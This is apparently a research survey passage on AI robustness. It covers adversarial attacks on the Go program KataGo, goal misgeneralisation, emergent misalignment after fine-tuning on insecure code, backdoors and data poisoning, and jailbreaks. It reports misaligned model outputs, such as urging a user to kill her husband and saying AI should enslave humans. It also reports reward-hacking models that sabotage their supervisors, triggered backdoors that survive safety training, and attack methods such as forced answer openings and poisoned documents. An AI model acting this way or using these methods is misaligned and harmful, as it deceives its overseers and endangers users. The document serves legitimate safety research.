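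### Defences, and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the old design judged the safety of groups too locally.

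The numbers in brackets are the defender's visits per move, where the researchers give them.

| Defence | Known attack, before | Known attack, after | New attack on the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 99.9% (no search) | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 97.3% (4,096) | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 97.3% (4,096) | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
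| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97.3% (4,096) | Low single digits | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 97.3% (4,096) | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence nearly eliminated the known attack but then lost many games to a new one. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. People find the differences subtle and the variants no harder to defend against. One quite different attack got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the developer added the latest attacks to KataGo's training, another ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. An expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

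The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program from the nine rounds, an attacker trained without access to the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker still needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

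### What random changes and deliberate search find

The coin agents mastered their training levels and KataGo outplays every human, but we can't tell from either result what the network has learned. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such fundamental conflict, since an ideal player would also beat every attacker. KataGo's weakness must therefore come from its training or its design.

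Random variation was enough to expose the coin agents, because their shortcut fails when the coin moves. KataGo's weakness is much harder to find. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program and used it to analyse games since it became public in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their attacker did. They also tried simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves, placing stones in a spiral or mirroring the opponent's play, but none worked well against the version with the passing rule.

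The two lines of work also evaluate remedies differently. Langosco and colleagues took the agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels and tested them on more levels with randomly placed coins, which measures average behaviour. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the Go defences only against the known attack, all of the defences would have looked successful. The coin result is therefore good evidence that the agents handle ordinary variation, but weak evidence about how they would handle levels designed to mislead them.

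Some newer methods bring the two approaches closer together. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a program that searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which an agent does badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies worst-case thinking to goals. Its method aims to minimise the agent's largest regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets.

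### Wrong goal or missing competence?

The coin agent ended up in the wrong place, while KataGo lost its game. When KataGo lost by passing, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its expected lead at about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. Passing would have been reasonable if the estimate had been right, so KataGo's goal seems to have been correct and its evaluation of the position badly wrong.

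Tests with more search support this reading. Wang and colleagues retested KataGo on ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. If an agent had a wrong goal, more search would only help it reach that goal. More search does not always close a competence gap, though. In five other positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

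It is less clear what KataGo's network fails to encode. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent ring shapes. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed only in one stone, which determined whether a ring was complete, and found strong differences in a few groups of activations in one layer. The network may therefore encode some information about rings but use it poorly.

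Langosco and colleagues define a wrong goal mathematically. Let $\tau$ be the record of an agent's moves and observations. They compare two explanations of it:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of the record of an agent's behaviour. The first assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, and is averaged over possible goals with weights $\eta(R)$. The second assumes that the agent has no goal and follows some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it sees. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the first probability is higher on average than the second.

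*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) tests the method on a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path that took the shortest route to where the goal used to be, and 6.7% for a path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route. However, the paths came from simple rules instead of trained networks, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings. The paper also notes that the definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward.

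Shah and colleagues add a condition: the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would get it to do the task well. This condition matters in the coin experiment because an agent that ignores a moved coin may not recognise it. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence on this point. Their method derived two candidate goals from the training data and unlabelled new levels, and a person picked the right one. After 100,000 further steps of training towards that goal, compared with 200 million for the standard agent, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, which suggests that part of the ability was already there. But the method is proprietary, and the result is only 16 percentage points above the script that moves right, so it falls well short of the "solving" claimed in the paper's title.

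KataGo might also meet this condition, since a little training on ring positions taught it to beat the original attacker. But no alternative goal explains its losses, so a lack of competence seems a better explanation.

Even the coin agent does not have one clear goal. One part of it chose moves and another estimated future reward. The estimate was highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so "go right" describes its moves better than "get to the wall".

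### Agents built on language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. There is less evidence on agents that run on language models, and it is harder to interpret because nobody has a simple description of everything such a model was trained on.

The closest test comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which put a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. But goal-like objects that served no purpose also systematically influenced its behaviour. The suggested explanation is that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instructions did not always override this association. Langosco and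 colleagues saw similar behaviour in an agent that trained where keys were scarce and kept collecting them after they became plentiful. They had set up the scarcity themselves, whereas the cause of the language model's behaviour remains a conjecture.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits two substantially different goals can produce an agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Shah and colleagues likewise warned that many of their examples were designed to fail, so they are little evidence of how common the failure is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, sometimes with a second goal after the first, to study how to predict what they will pursue in new mazes.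 The sequence matters because developers also train language models in several stages.

It is also unclear whether supervisors would notice a wrong goal. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Scoring each step of an agent's reasoning can expose errors early, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked on its own. That evidence does not show that such scoring catches an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

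Some tests of these agents also include an attacker, but they measure something narrower. AgentDojo, a test environment that the same review describes, measures whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can change the outcome of its task or cause a security violation. It does not measure whether the agent pursues a wrong goal of its own, which could happen even if the agent resisted all such instructions.

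## Experiments that change what language models are trained on

Nobody could confirm why useless keys influenced the language-model agent in the grid world, because nobody knows everything in its training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a finished model further on a small set of examples that they know completely, then comparing the model before and after. Companies routinely use this further training, called fine-tuning, to adapt a general model to a particular job.

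A chatbot goes through two stages of training before it is fine-tuned for a particular job. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One would expect fine-tuning on a single job to change how the model does that job and little else.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

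In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security vulnerability. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. On new requests of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

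The model's answers also changed on subjects unrelated to programming. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband could have him killed, and when asked for philosophical thoughts, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task.

To measure it, they asked the model eight open-ended questions many times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model 0%. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

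The 20% rate comes from selected questions that easily allow a sinister answer, so it does not estimate how often an ordinary user would get one. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

They varied the fine-tuning data to find out what mattered:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, unexplained | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but typically still refuses openly harmful requests |
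| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests (jailbreak tuning) | Complies with harmful requests, without the same broad misalignment |
| Insecure code tied to a trigger, such as a specific word | Misaligned answers only when the trigger appears |

The teaching version is the most informative control because the code is the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the answers may matter more than their content. The jailbreak comparison also matters in practice, because a developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with harmful requests would see it refuse most of them and could easily miss the change.

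Fine-tuning on data that contains no code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be malicious, had it continue number sequences, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers without the instructions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers mainly when they phrased the test questions like the training data. Numbers from a model with no instructions, or with instructions to be helpful, produced little or no misalignment. Format also mattered for models fine-tuned on code, which gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of a Python program.

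Betley and colleagues also tested whether misalignment appeared only late in fine-tuning, in which case developers could avoid it by stopping early. They evaluated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from Alibaba, every 10 training steps. Runs on secure and insecure code began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps. Their coding had already diverged, but coding skill kept improving after that, so stopping early would lose much of the intended improvement.

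In the other account, the effect comes from post-training, where a model might learn what misalignment looks like while learning to avoid it. But the effect also appeared in a version of Qwen that had only been pre-trained. That version answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues embedded their questions in a web program. It then gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version. They warn against reading much into the exact rates, because a hostile message inside a program can be both insecure code and a misaligned answer.

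### Characters learned from text

One explanation is that, to predict its pre-training text well, a model has to imitate the many kinds of people who write it or appear in it, including helpful experts, con men and villains. Fine-tuning on insecure code may then strengthen a character who would write such code, along with everything else that character tends to say.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's answers come from a mixture of a helpful assistant, which has a weight of 99.9% and writes insecure code 1% of the time, and a malicious character, which has a weight of 0.1% and writes it 80% of the time. Each insecure answer in the training data multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 80, so two examples raise them from about 0.001 to 6.4. If the user has asked for insecure code to show to a class, either character would supply it, so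 the odds don't change, which fits the teaching control.

Real training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps and doesn't update odds like this. The calculation also leaves out careless programmers, who write insecure code too. If a careless character started with a weight of 1% and wrote insecure code as often as the malicious one, it would end up with ten times the malicious one's weight, and the model should become more sloppy than hostile. The explanation therefore needs evidence from inside the model.

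Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance caused broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

Then they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, a technique called steering. Ten features stood out for making the model misaligned. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm.

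With 1,000 candidate features, some were bound to make the model misbehave, so finding ten that did is modest evidence by itself. Stronger evidence came from subtracting the same features from the activations of the fine-tuned models, which suppressed their misalignment even though Wang and colleagues limited how incoherent the steering could make the answers. The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

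Further evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward contains far less information than a full written answer, so the training seems unlikely to have built a malicious character from nothing. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of that reasoning it mentioned playing a "bad boy" or a similar role.

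Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public weights. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harm. This supports the idea that the characters come from pre-training. They did not retrain a model without the stories, so their results don't show that deleting them would prevent the effect.

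Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a simpler method. They recorded a model's activations under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind, and called the difference a persona vector. Narrow fine-tuning moves models along these vectors. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting the vectors during training or use can raise or lower emergent misalignment.

### Is the broad solution the easy one?

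A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or about everything. Both rules fit the training data equally well, much as "cow" and "grass" both fitted the farm photos, so something other than fit to the data must determine which rule the model learns.

Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different bad datasets moved a model's activations in very similar directions. They argued that these models converge on a shared direction for general misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises their later work, which compared the broad rule with a narrow one. The broad rule had a lower loss, was more stable, and had more influence on how the model processed pre-training text. The narrow rule has to encode both the badness and the condition under which it applies, and this extra condition plausibly makes it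 harder to learn.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a better solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the training steps are and when they shrink. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better than the other and was also better aligned on other subjects. Such a pair would suggest that training could reach a narrower solution.

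The largest gap of this kind was about 16 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only about 2 points on 320 questions, so the apparent advantage came mostly from testing on too few questions. In general, a better fit to the bad advice meant worse alignment elsewhere. These results come from one model and one dataset, and schedules are only one of many things that developers could change.

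Emergent misalignment may also be related to superposition. Minegishi and colleagues propose that training on a narrow task strengthens features that overlap with harmful ones, and so strengthens the harmful ones too. Training would then do by accident what an attacker does deliberately by nudging many overlapping features at once.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation rather than a model suddenly turning evil, and that it is strongest on questions that resemble the training data and weaker on less similar ones.

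Their measure uses the model as it was before fine-tuning:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x),\, \mu\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for a test question $x$, $\mu$ is the average of these lists over the prompts in the fine-tuning data, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity. A question that the model represents much like the training prompts has a distance near 0. Li and colleagues computed this distance for 822 real questions to chatbots that could plausibly get an evil answer. After fine-tuning, they had another model score how evil each answer was.

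In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil, which is −1 if one always falls as the other rises, averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the models before fine-tuning. Two choices make the −0.73 look stronger. Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation between single questions. They also reported the layer that worked best in each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The scoring is also noisy, and its correlation with human scores was only about 0.6.

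Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They could use a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The rest depends partly on the training data.

Li and colleagues used their idea to test the two rival explanations. First they rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, so it depends a good deal on whether the training data look like the test questions.

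They then checked whether datasets in different formats also produce the shared direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%. A remedy derived from one misaligned model can therefore make another worse.

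Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. They told four models to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers, and found no consistent relation between distance and evilness. The correlation averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for the instructions and 0.43 for the examples. But the correlations for the instructions varied widely between models, and Olmo's was −0.66, almost the same as its −0.65 after fine-tuning.

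Even a clear difference would be evidence only against a complete switch to an evil character. An instruction to be evil precedes every question, whereas fine-tuning may strengthen the same character more in familiar contexts than in unfamiliar ones. The distance would then predict where the character appears, and features such as the toxic persona would describe the character.

Li and colleagues also added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight original questions. This barely affected the meaning of the questions but greatly changed how evil the answers were. Distance did not predict these changes reliably. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. Li and colleagues did not search for the most damaging token, which an attacker would do.

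### How much of the score is misalignment?

All of these experiments use a language model as the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper asking for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs. The share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference between two studies' rates may therefore be due only to different judges or cut-offs.

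Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines a training method that reduces emergent misalignment, and recalculates the results with five cut-offs between 20 and 40. The method lowered the rate of misalignment in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off, but the average reduction ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points depending on the cut-off.

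A harder problem is that a bad answer may come from a damaged model rather than a malicious one. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, possibly including its reasoning ability or safety training. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular tastes in art and similar subjects and the other about toilet matters. Afterwards, 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. If training on bad advice makes a few per cent of answers misaligned, the result is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to training on harmless data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange and saw broad misalignment even with the answers that had the most votes, although the most disliked answers caused more.

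Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a test called EMERGE to separate these possibilities. It covers eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items in place of the usual eight questions. For each fine-tuning dataset, it leaves out the items from the same field, so that a model trained on bad medical advice earns nothing for more bad medical advice. The score for a behaviour $b$ is

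$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b(M)$ and $r_b(M')$ are the rates of the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 10% to 40% gives 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. The score is 1 if the model always shows the behaviour afterwards.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these control models had scores near zero. That is the best evidence so far that the bad answers, and not fine-tuning as such, cause the change. These were conventional good answers, though, so the controls don't cover strange but harmless data like those that Gupta and colleagues used. Some of the results, averaged over the 13 datasets, were:

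| Model | Average over the behaviours | Deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Part of Ministral's high score may reflect its loss of ability, measured on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. The Llama model lost little ability and still changed a lot, so loss of ability cannot be the whole explanation. The models were already deceptive on 46–70% of the items in the deception column before fine-tuning, so Gemma-4's score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left a large part of its unusual architecture unchanged.

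Scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions track the overall size of the change fairly well (correlation 0.84), but they don't show which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The original insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on the eight questions, averaged over these models, but discrimination shifted by 0.18, a change that a developer relying on those questions would have missed.

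Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relation with model size, whereas Betley and colleagues saw the effect grow with ability. The two findings may not conflict, since the eight models come from several developers and differ in many ways besides size.

### Hidden triggers and poisoned documents

The 6,000 coding tasks come from an earlier study of backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated the next. The backdoor persisted through the usual safety methods, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The theorems on undetectable backdoors left open whether a backdoor could persist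 through further training. This one did, although it was a simple backdoor that used no cryptography.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their result doesn't show how likely a model is to acquire such behaviour by itself. It does show that safety training that never includes the trigger may not remove the behaviour it sets off. Emergent misalignment without a trigger is much easier to remove. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced the rate to 0.5%. Presumably this works because the misalignment appears in every kind of conversation, so almost any good example counteracts it.

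Domingues and colleagues describe experiments by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which common remedies for emergent misalignment hid it. The repaired models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers in certain contexts, so the remedies had in effect unintentionally created a backdoor.

The number of bad examples an attacker needs depends on whether there is a trigger. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in fine-tuning sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples (4,500) were bad.

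Souly and colleagues (October 2025) pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Poisoning would then get easier as datasets grow, because a larger collection offers more places to put the same 250 documents.

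The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean text almost never contains it, so training on clean text does little to undo what the poisoned documents taught. Without a trigger, every correct answer about health counteracts the wrong ones. But the backdoor in the pre-training experiments only made models produce gibberish, and a model of 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. No one has yet shown that so few documents could plant something as complex as a hostile character.

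Defenders can try to find bad training examples by looking at how each one would change the model. The gradient of an example is the change that training on it would make to the weights. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The insecure examples' gradients were generally closer to those of the harmful answers, though only slightly in a Qwen model. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one was closer 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

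They used the same method on Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 post-training examples, and removed the 20% that pointed most towards unsafe answers. Few of these looked dangerous, and many were simple word problems or failed uses of software tools. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Removing harmless-looking data that could accidentally make a model less safe therefore also made a deliberate attack harder.

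### When cheating spreads

The datasets so far are mostly artificial, because researchers wrote or generated the bad answers for training. Reward hacking could produce the same kind of training signal without anyone intending it. A model rewarded for writing code that passes automatic tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, and training will then reinforce the cheating.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model became dishonest in related ways, growing more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage the people supervising it. It did not start praising dictators, and it scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, although the toxic persona feature was more active than before.

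An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), came closer to real conditions by using coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code when it worked as an agent, though the training had not asked for any of this.

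Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. This resembles the hidden misalignment that Domingues and colleagues describe, and fits Li and colleagues' finding that training has the most effect on questions similar to the training data.

The most surprising remedy was to change the wording of the training instructions. When they said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely failed to appear. As in the teaching control of Betley and colleagues, the same act no longer implied a bad character when the request made it legitimate. The researchers partly staged the starting point by supplying the information about cheating and choosing tasks that they knew to be vulnerable, but they did not stage the spread from cheating to sabotage.

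### An attack or an accident

Betley and colleagues mention both "accidental failures and intentional misuse" as risks of their finding, and the same 6,000 examples can illustrate either.

Security researchers see these experiments as evidence of a supply-chain threat, a danger that comes in through something a company gets from outside. Suppose a software firm buys coding examples from a contractor and fine-tunes its support chatbot on them. The contractor could supply code with subtle flaws. A filter for violent or hateful text would pass all of it, and if the flaws were tied to a trigger, the chatbot would pass the firm's own tests too. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a customer misuses a developer's fine-tuning service by submitting incorrect data that look innocent. One dataset that works is enough to establish the threat, so a security researcher would next ask how small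 and inconspicuous such a dataset can be.

To a safety researcher, the contractor may just have been careless. Nobody wanted a hostile chatbot, and the training generalised in a way that nobody predicted, as it did when the agents ran past the coin. One bad dataset shows that this can happen, but the researcher also needs to know how often ordinary data have this effect. There is less evidence on that. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned beforehand. The chemistry answers and the Anthropic study suggest that realistic data can sometimes cause it, but they don't show how common this is.

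A defence also has to do different things under the two readings. Wang and colleagues could see the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of a fine-tuning set was bad, although tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. That makes the feature a very useful alarm for accidents, but the people who produced the data were not trying to avoid setting it off. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for bad examples that don't raise the feature, just as he could look for examples whose gradients pass Reddy and colleagues' filter. Neither result comes from a test against an adaptive attack, and the Go programs also looked safe until somebody trained a new attacker against them.

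## Experiments on why refusals fail and on what internal activations reveal

Developers use post-training to teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, after pre-training has given it most of its abilities. A jailbreak works when the chatbot can understand and answer a harmful request but its refusal training does not generalise to that request. Attackers want an image classifier to make a mistake, but they want a chatbot to answer competently, so a jailbreak also fails if the chatbot misunderstands the request.

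### Two ways for refusal training to fall short

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusals fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can read and answer some inputs, such as requests in an unusual text encoding, that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

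The second cause resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the model keeps its abilities on the new input but does not behave as intended. It differs in that someone deliberately searched for the input.

Wei and colleagues built attacks from each principle and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in spring 2023. They used 32 requests based on the developers' safety tests and 317 new ones that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer directly. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in the first set and on over 96% of all the requests.

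The controls are better evidence for the explanation than the success rates are. When Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions in one attack, so that they no longer conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 did not give a restricted answer to any prompt in the set. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct because it relies on a guess about what the companies' safety training contained.

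They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives would remain and a more able model has more abilities for safety training to cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, finding that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and says the reasons for the failures are not well enough understood.

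### Refusals a few words deep

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so safety training can change a whole answer by changing how it starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

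Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer with first token $h_1$. The probability of the answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. Suppose that before safety training the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, which makes 0.4. Training that lowers the first factor to 0.001 makes the answer very unlikely, at 0.0008, even if the second factor doesn't change at all. But anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest with probability 0.8.

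Qi and colleagues first tested whether starting with a refusal is enough to make a model look safe without safety training. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers made these models begin with a refusal phrase, the most effective phrases cut the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had learned in pre-training that texts that start by refusing usually go on refusing.

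Next, they took a set of harmful answers and compared the models' next-token probabilities before and after safety training. The probabilities differed a great deal at the first few positions and much less later on. They suggest that the training data explain this. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow one.

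Attacks that force the opening of an answer exploit this. They succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 42.1% of cases with five forced tokens and 57.0% with forty. The attacker needs to control part of the answer. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some companies' interfaces also allowed it at the time.

Fine-tuning can also remove shallow refusals quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless data, in this case summaries of conversations, also raised the rate, to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens, the rate was 4.6% after full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without the penalty, and 3.2% after fine-tuning on the summaries. If refusal is this shallow, that may also be why jailbreak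 tuning can remove it without causing the broad misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code causes.

To make refusals deeper, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. Forced openings of five to forty tokens then succeeded in only 2.8% to 4.5% of cases. The success rate of GCG, the automated search for attack strings, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. The model's general usefulness barely changed.

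### Why the training stays near the start

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute refusal failures to the way models learn from sequences. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term. Bach and colleagues argue that safety training therefore remains incomplete for the later parts of an answer.

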